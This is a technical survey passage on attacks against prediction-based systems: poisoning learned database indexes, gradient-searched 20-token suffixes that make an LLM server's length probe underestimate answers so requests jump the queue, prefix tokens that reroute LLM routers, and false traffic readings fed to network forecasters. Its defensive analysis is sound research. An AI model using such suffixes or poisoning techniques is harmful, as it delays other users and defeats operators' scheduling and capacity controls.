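Before the attack, the line 0.03 × key + 2 is within 1 of every rank. After it, any line within 1 of the ranks at keys 0 and 3 must rise by at least 1 between them. Such a line would be above 35 at key 100, where the rank is 5, so the first segment must stop at key 3. The second segment starts at key 100 and must stop at key 103 for the same reason, so the last three keys need a third segment.

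Sato and colleagues prove that each poison key adds at most one segment, so two keys can add at most two. The bound holds because the builder can always split the affected segment at the new key and raise every predicted position after it by one. With a larger ε, a single key is rarely enough to break a segment. If the legitimate keys are reasonably spread out, 2ε + 1 poison keys (257 at ε = 128) next to the first key of a segment will cut that segment down to one legitimate key.

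The attack program works through the array from left to right. For each segment it tries ten budgets between 0 and 2ε + 1, and for each budget it looks for the run of consecutive integers that shortens the segment most. It searches only next to legitimate keys, where Sato and colleagues prove that a best choice for a single segment exists. Then it weighs the number of legitimate keys cut off against the number of poison keys used, so that the poison keys last to the end of the array.

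### A 120-fold increase in segments

The experiments assume a strong adversary that knows every legitimate key and the value of ε, and inserts its keys before the database builds the index. Its keys must fall between the smallest and largest legitimate keys, since keys outside that range would be easy to spot. Sato and colleagues set ε to 128 and let the adversary add 10% more keys, which their program took between 1 and 15 hours to compute. The Amzn and Osmc datasets have 800 million legitimate keys each, and the others in the table have 200 million each. The B+-tree figures are for the same poisoned data.

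| Dataset | Segments before and after | PGM-index size before and after (MB) | B+-tree size (MB) | PGM-index lookup before and after (µs) | B+-tree lookup (µs) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| YCSB | 663; 79,800 | 0.01; 1.2 | 15.6 | 0.65; 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Longitudes | 13,700; 92,400 | 0.2; 1.4 | 15.6 | 0.77; 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Longlat | 58,100; 138,000 | 0.9; 2.2 | 15.6 | 0.84; 0.85 | 0.80 |
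| Face | 256,000; 374,000 | 4.0; 5.9 | 15.6 | 0.76; 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Amzn | 268,000; 670,000 | 4.2; 10.5 | 62.3 | 0.80; 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Osmc | 668,000; 1,000,000 | 10.4; 15.7 | 62.3 | 0.92; 1.03 | 0.93 |

The number of segments grew 120-fold on YCSB and between 1.46-fold and 6.73-fold on the other five datasets. These ratios exaggerate how uneven the attack was. With 20 million poison keys, the adversary added about 79,000 segments to YCSB, 79,000 to Longitudes, 80,000 to Longlat and 118,000 to Face. YCSB has the largest ratio because its keys are spread almost evenly, so the builder needed only 663 segments before the attack. A small starting size also explains the largest increase in the paper, the 35,770-fold growth on YCSB of PGM++, a later variant of the index that took up only about 50 bytes before poisoning.

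The increase in segments depends heavily on which keys the adversary adds. Adding the same number of keys at random raised the segment count at most 2.4-fold on YCSB and 1.3-fold on the other datasets. Knowing ε helps the adversary but isn't essential. When Sato and colleagues computed the poison keys for the wrong ε, the count on YCSB still grew at least 22.7-fold. Fewer poison keys can also have a large effect on data as regular as YCSB, where adding 1% more keys raised the count 15.5-fold, though that still means inserting two million records.

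To see whether a better attack could do much more damage, Sato and colleagues calculated an upper bound for each dataset on the number of segments an adversary could force. They assumed that the slopes of the builder's lines were fixed in advance and that the adversary could insert the same key repeatedly. Both assumptions favor the adversary, so no attack under the real rules can exceed the bound. The bound was never more than 1.92 times what their attack achieved, so the attack always reached at least 52% of the optimum. For YCSB, the bound is about 130,000 segments, or 196 times the original number.

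An operator with a clean copy of the keys can calculate this ceiling in advance. Like the bounds for corrupted samples in set cover and Steiner tree, it limits the damage an adversary can do with a given corruption budget, but it applies to one dataset instead of all inputs.

### The earlier attack on recursive models

*The Price of Tailoring the Index to Your Data* (Kornaropoulos, Ren and Tamassia, 2020) presented the first poisoning attack on a learned index. The attack targets the recursive model index (RMI), the design that started the field. In an RMI, a neural network at the top sends each key to one of many linear regressions, often thousands, and each regression predicts positions within its own block of keys. The number of models is fixed, so poison keys can't make the models take up more memory, but they do make the predictions less accurate, which lengthens the local search.

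In earlier poisoning attacks on regression, the adversary could choose both coordinates of a false data point. In an index the adversary chooses only the key, and the other keys determine its rank. Kornaropoulos and colleagues therefore wrote a greedy attack that repeatedly inserts whichever key most increases the model's mean squared error. On synthetic data, the attack raised the error of the whole index up to 300-fold and that of a single regression up to 3,000-fold. (The paper's abstract gives 3,000 for both, but the experiments show 300 for the whole index.) On 5,300 distinct salaries of Miami-Dade County employees, the attack raised the error of the whole index 4- to 24-fold and that of a single regression up to 70-fold.

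These multiples overstate the delay. They are ratios of squared errors, so a 300-fold rise means predictions are typically about 17 times as far off. A binary search over a range 17 times as wide needs only about four more steps. Kornaropoulos and colleagues did not time lookups, because the fast code behind the original RMI results was not public. When Sato and colleagues later ran this attack on their own large datasets, it slowed the RMI by at most 4%. Their PGM-index keys, which were not designed for the RMI, slowed it by up to 40%.

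*Mathematical Foundations of Poisoning Attacks on Linear Regression over Cumulative Distribution Functions* (Sato, Aumüller and Matsui, 2026) gives the first proof that the best single poison key always sits next to a legitimate one, as the 2020 greedy attack assumes. With several poison keys, the greedy method can miss the best attack, though it usually comes close. In one seven-key example it inserts 12 and then 10, while the best pair is 37 and 38. Across 3,000 test cases, the upper bound on the error any attack could cause was never more than 1.25 times the greedy attack's error, and it averaged 1.03 times. For a single regression over 1,000 keys, 20% poison keys made lookups up to 1.6 times slower.

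The result about neighbouring keys means that poisoned keys are hard to filter out. Robust regression methods reduce the influence of outliers, but these keys lie close to legitimate ones, often in the most crowded parts of the array.

### Inserting keys while ALEX is running

ALEX is a learned index built for databases that constantly take in new records. It uses a tree of linear models over arrays that have gaps for new keys. When an array fills up or its model becomes too inaccurate, ALEX expands or splits the array and refits the models.

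*Poisoning Learned Index Structures* (Jue, 2026) compares poisoning before construction with insertions at run time. In the first test, the adversary added 5% to 20% more keys to datasets of up to 100,000 keys before ALEX built its index. Lookups took between 0.855 and 1.029 times as long as on clean data. Since some poisoned indexes were faster than clean ones, most of this variation is probably noise.

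In the second test, ALEX started with a clean index. The adversary inserted up to 200,000 keys in batches, and Jue timed lookups of the original keys after each batch. At the peak, lookups were up to 2.8 times slower, and lookup times often settled at a raised level instead of recovering. Jue attributes the difference to maintenance, because each batch forces local expansions and splits whose effects accumulate. Both tests count as training-time manipulation here because ALEX fits its models to the inserted keys.

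It is less clear how much of the run-time slowdown requires an adversary. One version of the attack inspected the index and inserted keys beside the longest full stretch of its largest array. The other drew random keys from the overall range and used no feedback. By the end, the random version often did at least as much damage as the informed one, so a large batch of honest records might slow ALEX too. Jue used a B-tree for comparison only in the first test, and so didn't measure how much the same insertions would slow an ordinary index. The damage also depended on the data. On the Facebook dataset, the inserted keys fell among a narrow band of existing keys and left most of the index unaffected.

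Poisoning before construction can also harm ALEX. Jue measured only lookup time, on fairly small datasets. Sato and colleagues loaded their PGM-index poison keys into ALEX along with 200 million legitimate keys, and the index became 98.6 times larger on YCSB and 129 times larger on evenly distributed synthetic keys.

*Algorithmic Complexity Attacks on Dynamic Learned Indexes* (Yang, 2024) describes a more serious failure, in which a few hundred well-chosen insertions at run time can make ALEX run out of memory. The insertions trigger a mechanism that ALEX's designers added to deal with very heavy computation. An operator hit by this attack could lose the service as well as the savings expected from the model.

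### Correct answers at a higher price

These attacks slow lookups by making the index's predictions worse. A bad prediction lengthens the search but doesn't make the index return the wrong record, because the last step of a lookup compares stored keys with the requested one.

The PGM-index also keeps its worst-case bound on lookup time, which grows with log m + log ε, where m is the number of segments. A 120-fold increase in m adds only about 7 to log₂ m, which is consistent with the slowdown of at most 22% that Sato and colleagues measured. In the terms used for ski rental, the robustness guarantee holds, but the adversary removes some of the benefit of a good prediction. Liu (2024) proves in *Why Are Learned Indexes So Effective but Sometimes Ineffective?* that lookups in a PGM-index of N keys take time proportional to log log N with high probability, much better than the log N of a B-tree.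 A result that holds with high probability still allows exceptions, which an adversary can try to construct.

On YCSB and Amzn, lookups in the unpoisoned PGM-index took 16% to 19% less time than in the B+-tree, and the attack removed almost all of that advantage. The attack also reduced the PGM-index's memory advantage, but the poisoned index was still smaller than the B+-tree on all six datasets in the table, by a factor of 2.6 on Face and 13 on YCSB.

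The worst-case bound for single lookups doesn't extend to range queries, which ask for all keys between two values. According to *Dynamic Indexing Through Learned Indices with Worst-case Guarantees* (Gæde, van der Hoog and colleagues, 2025), the usual updatable PGM-index keeps its keys in buckets of doubling size and fits a new model whenever it merges buckets, which is how a newly inserted key reaches the model. To delete a key, the index inserts a marker called a tombstone, and the key and tombstone both stay in place until a merge brings them together. A range query may therefore have to pass over many deleted keys. In the worst case, its time grows with the largest size the database has ever had, even if it returns nothing. A user who can insert and delete records in bulk might exploit this without corrupting the model's predictions. Gæde and colleagues offer a version whose range queries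 avoid this problem, but its updates are slower.

An operator who chooses a learned index for its size and speed on current data trusts that the people who write records won't choose keys to make the data hard to fit. How safe this is depends on who picks the keys. If the database numbers its own records in sequence, outsiders can add records but can't choose their keys. Kornaropoulos and colleagues point to riskier cases, such as medical databases where patients contribute their own data, and shared lists of cyberattack signs that any user can add to.

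An operator can't discard suspicious keys, because the database still has to find those records. More complex models might fit the poisoned data better, but they would use up the time and memory that a learned index is meant to save. Sato and colleagues suggest moving suspicious or hard-to-fit keys into a separate structure, but nobody has yet tested this against their attack. A simpler precaution is to reserve enough memory for the ceiling they calculate. Since the index's size is roughly proportional to the number of segments, the ceiling for 10% poison keys is about 2 MB on YCSB and 10.5 MB on Face, both below the B+-tree's 15.6 MB.

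## Request text that misleads a scheduler's length prediction

Some shared language-model servers decide which request to serve next by predicting the length of each answer from the text of the request. A user can word a request so that the server predicts a short answer and serves it earlier. That user may have more to gain from a bad prediction than someone who poisons a learned index, which slows the index down for everyone.

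### Why servers predict the length of an answer

A language model generates its answer one token at a time, so the time a request takes depends largely on the answer's length. A server works on as many requests as its memory allows, and the rest wait. If the server starts requests in order of arrival, one long answer can delay many short ones.

If a machine runs one job at a time and all the jobs are waiting at the start, running the shortest first gives the lowest possible average completion time. When a long job runs directly before a short one, swapping them makes the short job finish earlier by the length of the long one and the long job finish later by the length of the short one, without affecting any other job. Each such swap lowers the average, and swaps remain possible until the jobs are in order of length.

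A server can't determine the length of an answer until the model finishes generating it. Theorists call the problem of scheduling jobs of unknown length non-clairvoyant scheduling. Without predictions, the best method is round-robin, which divides the machine equally among all unfinished jobs and has a competitive ratio of 2 for total completion time.

### From prompt to priority

*Don't Stop Me Now* (Shahout, Malach and colleagues, 2024) describes TRAIL, a scheduler that predicts the length of an answer using the same model that writes it. As the model reads a prompt, each layer converts every token into a list of numbers, called an internal representation. TRAIL averages the eleventh layer's representations over the prompt and passes the result to a probe, a small classifier that assigns a probability to each of ten ranges of answer length. TRAIL uses these probabilities to calculate an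 expected number of tokens. It runs the requests with the shortest expected remaining length first.

In the original system, a separate small language model makes the first estimate, and the probe revises it after every token. In the version that researchers later attacked, the probe also makes the first estimate itself.

A new request with a lower length estimate can interrupt a running one, but only early in the running request's output. The survey *Queueing, Predictions, and LLMs* (2025) explains that a request takes up little memory at first, so pausing it then ties up little memory. TRAIL allows interruptions only for the first C × r tokens, where r is the first estimate and C is normally 0.8. A request with an estimate of 400 tokens can be interrupted until token 320, while one with an estimate of 50 can be interrupted only until token 40. A low estimate therefore moves a request forward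 and also protects it sooner.

On Alpaca, a public set of instructions, TRAIL cut average completion time by a factor of 1.66 to 2.01 compared with vLLM, a widely used serving program that takes requests in order of arrival.

### A suffix that makes a long answer look short

In *Jumping the Line*, Dai, Shahout and Sharif (2026) attacked the scheduler that Shahout had helped to design. The attacker adds 20 tokens to the end of its own request. The model, the probe, the scheduler and everyone else's requests stay the same, so the attack manipulates the prediction at inference time, through a feature of an incoming request.

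The attacker needs white-box access to the model and the probe to find the 20 tokens. The attacker computes how the predicted length, which the user never sees, would respond to small changes in each added token, and uses this gradient to pick promising replacements. They try up to 64 of them, keep the one that gives the lowest prediction, and repeat the process 30 times. Other researchers developed this search to make models comply with harmful requests.

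Dai and colleagues tested four models on 200 requests from Alpaca and 200 from UltraChat, a set of chat conversations. They capped answers at 512 tokens. They used a language model to judge whether each Alpaca answer was better than the one in the dataset.

| Model | Fall in predicted length, Alpaca | Answer length before and after, Alpaca (tokens) | Answers judged better than the dataset's, before and after | Fall in predicted length, UltraChat |
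| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B | 83.4% | 455; 448 | 84%; 23% | 25.3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 79.3% | 410; 362 | 80.5%; 55.5% | 32.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 76.6% | 396; 368 | 89%; 74% | 25.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.6% | 408; 271 | 93.5%; 63% | 6.9% |

The attack lowered the predicted lengths much more than it shortened the actual answers, though Qwen's answers did become a third shorter. The attack was weaker on UltraChat, perhaps because the probes were trained on Alpaca.

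These probes were poor predictors even without an attack. They were trained on the lengths of the dataset's answers, which are much shorter than the models' own, so they typically predicted about 105 tokens for a Llama-3-8B answer of more than 400. Dai and colleagues therefore trained another probe on answers that Llama-3-8B wrote. It ranked new requests well, with a rank correlation of 0.91, but the attack still cut its average estimate from 416 tokens to 48, while the answers shortened from 426 tokens to 346.

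Revising the estimate while the model writes weakens the attack. Among answers of at least 256 tokens, the attack initially lowered the original probe's estimate by 95 tokens on average. After the model had written 256 tokens, the reduction was down to 20. But by then the scheduler has already started the request early.

### How much time the attacker gains

The timing tests used Llama-3-8B on a single processor. Dai and colleagues built five workloads, each with 20 ordinary requests and five from the attacker, and ran each with and without the suffixes. When the server could handle 16 requests at once, the suffixes made the attacker's requests finish 1.53 times as fast on average and moved them up four or five places out of 25. When it could handle 64, the attacker's requests finished 1.33 times as fast.

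The second figure is odd, because all 25 requests fit into 64 places and there is hardly a queue to jump. Much of the speed-up came from shorter answers. Although the suffixes barely shortened Llama's answers across the 200 Alpaca requests, they did shorten those in the timing workloads. Dai and colleagues ran a further batch of tests with 16 places to separate the causes:

| What changed for the attacker's requests | Speed-up | 95% interval |
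| --- | --- | --- |
| Suffix and false estimate | 1.43 | 0.99 to 1.88 |
| Suffix, with the server working in order of arrival | 1.22 | 0.99 to 1.44 |
| False estimate only, with the original text | 1.10 | 1.01 to 1.19 |
| Suffix and false estimate, with every answer fixed at 512 tokens | 1.05 | 0.92 to 1.18 |

The false estimate alone therefore had an effect of about 10%. The effect might be larger on a busy server, since these tests never had more than nine requests waiting.

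The attack also makes the attacker's own answers worse. The share of Llama-3-8B's answers that beat the dataset's fell from 84% to 23%, and stopping the search early made the answers even worse. Asking in plain words for a brief, complete answer raised the share to 90.5% and shortened the average answer to 315 tokens. Someone who wants a good answer quickly would therefore do better to ask for a short one, and the attack makes more sense for someone who wants to delay other people.

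Attackers may not need access to an operator's private probe, which few of them will have. Suffixes built for Llama-3-8B lowered the length estimates of Mistral's probe by 58.8% on average, and suffixes built for Mistral lowered those of Llama's probe by 25.2%. The two probes shared a design and training data, so an unfamiliar probe might be harder to mislead.

### The users who wait

With 16 places, the other users' requests finished faster on average during the attack by a factor of 1.05, which is within the noise. But 43% of them finished later than before, and about one in twenty took at least 1.45 times as long.

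It is hard to tell how much of this the attack caused. Random variation alone would make about half of all requests slower. One search by Dai and colleagues went wrong and raised the estimates, which pushed the attacker's requests back. Even then, the worst-hit ordinary requests took 1.44 times as long.

As an example of the harm, suppose an honest user has a job of 4 units, an attacker has one of 10, and the machine runs the job with the shortest predicted length first.

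| Prediction for the attacker's job | Honest job finishes | Attacker's job finishes | Total completion time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 (correct) | 4 | 14 | 18 |
| 1 (false) | 14 | 10 | 24 |

The false prediction raises the total by a third, from 18 to 24, but the honest user waits 14 units instead of 4. A guarantee that the total never exceeds twice the optimum would still hold, because it allows a total of up to 36.

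An attacker who makes its job look longer than it is mostly hurts itself. Dell'Amico, Carra and colleagues (2014), in *Revisiting Size-Based Scheduling with Estimated Job Sizes*, note that overestimating a job delays only that job, whereas underestimating a large one can block many others. Once an underestimated job has run past its estimate, its predicted remaining time is zero or less, so no new job can look shorter and interrupt it.

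The starting point is a scheduler that guarantees that no job finishes later than it would under equal sharing, provided the job sizes are correct. The scheduler simulates a machine that divides its time equally among the jobs, and serves them in the order in which they would finish on that machine. The false prediction breaks this guarantee, because the honest job finishes at time 14 but would finish at time 8 under equal sharing.

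The correction by Dell'Amico and colleagues makes all jobs that are overdue in the simulation share the real machine. In the example this helps very little, and the honest job finishes at 13. But if the attacker's job took 1,000 units, the honest job would still finish at 13, instead of at 1,004 without the correction.

### Proved bounds on the total

Kumar and colleagues prove that a scheduler that blindly follows predicted lengths has no constant competitive ratio. If n short jobs wait behind a very long one, the ratio approaches n + 1. Their remedy, preferential round-robin, gives a share 1 − λ of the machine to the job with the shortest prediction and divides the rest equally among all unfinished jobs. As in ski rental, a smaller λ means more trust in the predictions. The consistency is 1 + λ/(2(1 − λ)) and the robustness is 2/λ, so λ = 1/2 gives a consistency of 1.5 and a robustness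 of 4.

The best possible trade-off for deterministic algorithms remained unknown until Benomar and Perchet (2026) found it in *Pareto-optimal Non-Clairvoyant Scheduling with Predictions*. Suppose that at some moment every unfinished job is about to end. An algorithm with robustness R must have paid at most R times the best total for those shortened jobs, because an opponent could make them all end right then. Benomar and Perchet's algorithm keeps to this limit at every moment. As long as the limit allows, it runs the job that the prediction puts first on its own. Otherwise it gives the other jobs just enough time to stay within the limit. Its consistency is

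R × (1 − (1 − (R + 2)/R²)^(R/(R + 2))),

and they prove that no deterministic algorithm with robustness R > 2 can do better.

| Robustness | Consistency of preferential round-robin | Best possible consistency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 2 | 1.16 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 1.08 |
| 6 | 1.25 | 1.03 |
| 10 | 1.125 | 1.01 |

For the same consistency, a scheduler can have much stronger protection against false predictions than a skier can in ski rental. At a consistency of 1.1, the scheduler can have a robustness of about 3.6, while the skier must accept 11.

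Li, Christianson and Li (2026), in *Near-Optimal Consistency–Robustness Bounds for Non-Clairvoyant Scheduling*, independently proved the same limit for large numbers of jobs. Their basic algorithm returns to round-robin at the first wrong prediction, so an attacker could remove the benefit of predictions for everybody with one request. Benomar and Perchet call this algorithm brittle. Li and colleagues also give a version that tolerates small errors.

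Even with these bounds, the honest user can face a long wait. When Benomar and Perchet's algorithm runs the two jobs with R = 3, both users wait while the attacker's job runs alone, so their combined wait after t units is 2t. The smallest possible combined wait for the shortened jobs is t, because the honest job has received no time. The ratio is 2, within the limit of 3, so the algorithm never has to share the machine and the honest job finishes at 14. If the attacker's job took 1,000 units, the honest user would wait until 1,004, and the combined wait of 2,004 would still be less than twice the optimum of 1,008.

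Preferential round-robin with λ = 1/2 has a weaker bound on the total but protects the honest user better when the attacker's job is long. The honest job always gets at least a quarter of the machine, so it finishes by time 16 however long the attacker's job runs. In the original example, it finishes at time 14, no earlier than before.

### What TRAIL guarantees

TRAIL has no proved consistency or robustness bound. Shahout and colleagues derive a formula for the average response time in a simplified queue with one server and no memory limit. They assume that jobs arrive at random and that each pair of true and predicted lengths is an independent draw from a fixed distribution. The second assumption fits ordinary prediction errors but not errors that an attacker chooses.

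Other work on language-model servers does include worst-case proofs. Chen, Ye and Zhou (2025), in *Adaptively Robust LLM Inference Optimization under Prediction Uncertainty*, bound the competitive ratio by a constant multiple of log(u/ℓ) when each answer's length lies between a predicted minimum ℓ and maximum u. The theorem assumes those limits are correct, so it doesn't cover a suffix that pushes the predicted maximum below the true length.

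Feng, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Competitive Non-Clairvoyant KV-Cache Scheduling for LLM Inference*, schedule requests without length predictions, so an attacker has none to falsify. They prove a competitive ratio of at most 61.92 for a batch of requests on a server with limited memory. This is the first constant bound for the problem, but it is too loose to help an operator much in estimating actual waiting times.

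The words "consistency" and "robustness" often refer to proved bounds, but *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* (2026) uses them for two parts of a priority score: the expected length and an average over the longest plausible lengths. Both come from the same predicted distribution, so request text that shifts the distribution could lower both.

### Coarser estimates

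An operator can also reduce the advantage of a low estimate by rounding every estimate up to a multiple of a fixed number of tokens, as Dai and colleagues did. With 16 places, intervals of 32 tokens left the attacker's speed-up at 1.42. Intervals of 128 tokens reduced it to 1.25, close to the 1.22 that the suffix achieved when the server handled requests in order of arrival. The slowdown among the worst-hit ordinary requests fell from 1.43 to 1.13.

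Coarse intervals also hide real differences between requests. Without an attack, estimates averaged about 105 tokens, so many would round to 128 and the scheduler would treat those requests as equally long. That may have done little harm in these tests because the predictor was weak. When Dai and colleagues instead raised all estimates below 120 tokens to 120, ordinary requests finished about 3% faster even without an attack. Making a better predictor's estimates coarser would probably do more harm.

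### When the person who gains supplies the input

Using TRAIL requires assuming that users write their requests to get answers and not to influence the length estimate, even though each user gains from a low estimate. A scheduler that didn't need this assumption would be strategy-proof, meaning that no user could benefit by misrepresenting a job. Serving jobs in order of arrival has this property.

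In *Scalable Verification of GNN-Based Job Schedulers*, Wu, Barrett and colleagues (2022) checked whether users can gain by lying to Decima, a neural network that schedules jobs on computing clusters using features such as the number of tasks in a job and their estimated duration. Their tool either proves that no false report within a given range helps the user or finds one that does. When the user could inflate these features up to 20-fold, the tool found a successful lie in 20 of 298 cases, although the paper's counts of proved, disproved and undecided cases add up to 305. In a test that followed Decima through five successive decisions, with inflation of up to tenfold, lying worked in 8 of 30 cases.

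Wu and colleagues chose situations where two jobs had similar scores, so these shares overstate how often a lie would work in ordinary use. Decima's users gained by exaggerating their work, whereas TRAIL's attacker has to make a job look small, so an operator can't assume that lies will only go in one direction.

A similar conflict of interest arises when a service uses a learned router to send easy queries to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model. *Rerouting LLM Routers* (2025) describes short token sequences that, when placed before a query, make the router send it to the expensive model. Instructing the router to treat the query as complex did not work well.

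If users had to declare their jobs' lengths, the operator could stop any job that overran, so understating the length would be risky. TRAIL's users declare nothing, and cutting off answers at the predicted length would punish honest users for the probe's mistakes. The server can still count the tokens it has produced, which no prompt can falsify, and lower the priority of a request that has far exceeded its first estimate. TRAIL's limit on interruptions hinders this, because a request with an estimate of 50 tokens can no longer be interrupted by the time it has overrun.

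## False traffic measurements in a forecaster that keeps retraining

A scheduler like TRAIL uses a request's text only to place that request in the queue, but a mobile network uses each traffic measurement several times, first as an input to its next few forecasts and later as training data for the forecasting model. One false measurement can therefore do harm long after the attacker has stopped.

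A mobile network operator forecasts the traffic in each cell (the area around one antenna) and reserves capacity in advance. If it reserves too little, it breaks the service-level agreements (SLAs) that promise customers a certain quality, and may have to pay penalties. If it reserves too much, it pays for unused capacity.

Reserving too little capacity and reserving too much are not equally harmful, so some forecasters, such as the neural network DeepCog, predict the capacity to reserve instead of the traffic itself. With capacity and traffic measured as shares of peak traffic, DeepCog's loss function can be set so that any shortage gives a loss of 1 plus a tenth of the shortfall. Under the same setting, the loss falls linearly from 1 to 0 as spare capacity grows from 0 to 0.1, and beyond that it equals the spare capacity in excess of 0.1. A forecaster trained this way predicts slightly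 more capacity than the traffic is likely to need.

### Attacking a live forecast

Miermont, Fiandrino and Suarez-Tangil (2026), in *On the Effects of Online Black-Box Attacks against Mobile Network Capacity Forecasters*, attacked DeepCog models under the time constraints of a live network. The model reads the six latest measurements, but the attacker can change only the current one because the other five are already fixed. That measurement stays in the input for six successive forecasts, so changing it affects all six. The attacker must choose the change without knowing future traffic, whereas many earlier attacks on time series let the attacker rewrite a whole input sequence knowing the correct answer.

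In each interval, the attacker estimates the next interval's traffic with its own forecasting model. It then queries the target model for three forecasts: one with the current measurement unchanged, one with it raised by a fixed amount ε, and one with it lowered by ε. The attacker scores each forecast against its estimate using DeepCog's loss function and makes whichever change gives the highest loss. If neither change raises the loss, it leaves the measurement alone.

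Suppose the attacker expects traffic of 0.50 and the model would reserve 0.60, which causes no loss. Raising the measurement would move the reservation to 0.68 and cause a loss of 0.08, while lowering it would move the reservation to 0.49 and cause a loss of about 1, so the attacker lowers it. If the model would reserve 0.80 instead, a small push downwards would only reduce the waste, and the attacker does more harm by pushing the forecast up.

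The attacker must know the cell's traffic, which it can reconstruct with a software radio from unencrypted control messages. It must also be able to query the target model, or train a substitute that behaves similarly, and it must control enough devices to change the traffic by ε. It can raise the measurement by sending more data, but lowering it is harder because the attacker can only disconnect devices that were already transmitting.

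The network's counters work correctly throughout, but the operator also assumes that the traffic they record is a fair guide to the traffic that follows, which can't be checked from the counters. Apruzzese, Vladimirov and colleagues (2022), in *Wild Networks*, had already argued that a 5G subscriber could attack a network's models from their own devices, without breaking into anything. In simulations of six network functions, such attacks did less damage than ones that assume inside access, but they were much easier to mount.

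Miermont and colleagues tested their method on two sets of real traffic records. One covers 25 cells in central Milan in 2013, at ten-minute intervals, and the other covers 30 cells at hourly intervals and comes from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU). They trained a separate model for each cell. With ε at 10% of peak traffic, the results were:

| Measure | Milan, before and after | ITU, before and after |
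| --- | --- | --- |
| Average loss | 0.13; 0.31 | 0.13; 0.23 |
| Forecasts that break an SLA | 2.9%; 10.5% | 2.3%; 4.4% |

The attack moved the forecasts by similar amounts, about 21% in the Milan data and 17% in the ITU data. It caused more SLA violations in Milan because more of the forecasts there were only just above the traffic. A model that wastes little capacity is therefore easier to push into a shortage, even if its average loss is the same.

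These figures depend on how well the attacker predicts traffic. Miermont and colleagues simulated the attacker's estimates by adding random noise to the true future values. In the table, these estimates were typically off by about 16% of the peak, which is larger than the change the attacker makes. With perfect predictions, the loss in Milan would have risen to 3.1 times its normal level instead of 2.4 times. As a baseline, they also raised or lowered each measurement at random, which did less damage. A real attacker's estimates might be biased as well as noisy, and nobody has tried the attack on a working network.

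After the attack stopped, the harm was greatest in the next forecast, still noticeable in the one after that, and then faded as unaltered measurements replaced the altered ones in the input.

### The same measurements as training data

Traffic patterns change, so operators periodically retrain their forecasters on recent records. Miermont and colleagues tested how altered measurements would affect retraining by training new Milan models entirely on them and evaluating the models on clean data. With ε at 10% of the peak, the noisy-estimate attack raised the average loss by 0.06 compared with training on clean records. Random changes of the same size raised it by 0.10, while changes chosen with perfect knowledge of the future raised it by only 0.01. With ε at 20% of the peak, random changes raised the loss by 0.25 and the noisy-estimate attack raised it by 0.02.

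Miermont and colleagues suggest that well-aimed changes follow a regular pattern, which a model can learn without getting worse on clean data. An attacker who wants lasting damage might therefore do better with random noise. But the attacker here chose each change to spoil the next forecast, so the result is weak evidence about an attacker who plans for retraining.

Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2020), in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, set out that attacker's problem. At step t the environment produces a sample z(t). The attacker sees the sample and the learner's current parameters θ(t), and submits an altered sample a(t) in its place. The learner then updates its parameters:

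θ(t+1) = f(θ(t), a(t)).

The attacker knows the update rule f and all past samples, but not the future samples or the distribution they come from. Its loss at each step depends on how far a(t) is from z(t) and how far θ(t) is from the parameters it wants. It tries to minimise the total loss over all steps, with later steps weighted slightly less.

The alteration that works best at one step may be a poor choice overall, because it also changes the parameters from which every later update starts. The attacker therefore estimates the distribution from the samples seen so far, plans many steps ahead, carries out only the first step, and plans again. In one test, the learner tracked two clusters centred on −1 and +1, and the attacker wanted it to place them at −3 and +3. Over 500 steps, the attacker's total loss was 3,643 when it did nothing, 3,372 when it minimised each step's loss separately,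 and 1,265 when it planned ahead. That was almost as low as the 1,256 achievable with the whole sequence known in advance. When planning ahead, the attacker made large alterations early to move the parameters, then small ones to hold them in place.

Zhang and colleagues also bound how much the attacker loses by having to estimate the distribution. With their settings, the bound is informative only when the estimate is within about 1% of the true distribution. The experiments are therefore better evidence that the forecaster gains little protection from the attacker's ignorance of the future.

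### One reading, two errors

A simple forecaster makes it easy to separate the immediate and lasting effects. Traffic is normally 100 units per hour, 40 of which come from the attacker's devices. The forecast for the next hour is the mean of the latest reading and a learned running average θ, and the network reserves the forecast plus 10. Retraining replaces θ with 0.9θ + 0.1 × reading, but each reading is stored for six hours before it is used in retraining. The attacker's devices send nothing in hour 1, so the reading is 60, and then they resume normal traffic.

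| Hour forecast | Latest reading | Learned average θ | Forecast | Capacity | Shortage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 60 | 100 | 80 | 90 | 10 |
| 3 to 7 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 110 | 0 |
| 8 | 100 | 96 | 98 | 108 | 0 |
| 9 | 100 | 96.4 | 98.2 | 108.2 | 0 |
| 15 | 100 | 98.1 | 99.0 | 109.0 | 0 |

The false reading lowers the forecast for hour 2 by 20, and everything looks normal for the next five hours. When the forecaster retrains on that reading, its forecast falls by 2, and this error shrinks by a tenth each hour. The later errors also total 20, but the spare capacity absorbs them, so only hour 2 has a shortage.

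To keep θ near 80, an attacker could produce seven readings of 60 in a row and then hold later readings at 80. Zhang and colleagues' planner found this strategy of a large effort followed by a smaller one that continues until the attack ends.

The update rule also determines which readings matter most. In the example, the newest reading to reach θ has a weight of 0.1, and one from seven hours earlier has a weight of less than 0.05. Wang and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, let an attacker alter a limited number of examples in a stream of 400. For an attacker who cared only about the final model, the best examples to alter were near the end of the stream if the learner's step size was constant or fell slowly, and near the start if it fell quickly. The learner was more vulnerable when the step size fell quickly, because a few early examples largely fixed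 its parameters. Wang and Chaudhuri recommend methods in which no model depends heavily on a few examples, such as averaging the parameters over the second half of training, though they did not test this.

### Where accuracy collapses

A model's decisions can change abruptly even when its parameters drift gradually. In *Attacks on Online Learners*, Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti (2023) studied a classifier that learns from a stream of labelled examples while an attacker alters the labels, trying to make it give the opposite answer every time. A number C sets the attacker's penalty for each alteration, so a smaller C means a stronger attack. For a linear model that learns from very large batches, they prove that the parameters settle at a fraction 1/(1 + C) of the way from the values they would reach without an attack to the attacker's target.

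At C = 1 the parameters are halfway between two opposite models. As the attack's strength passes this point, the classifier goes from being right about everything to being wrong about everything.

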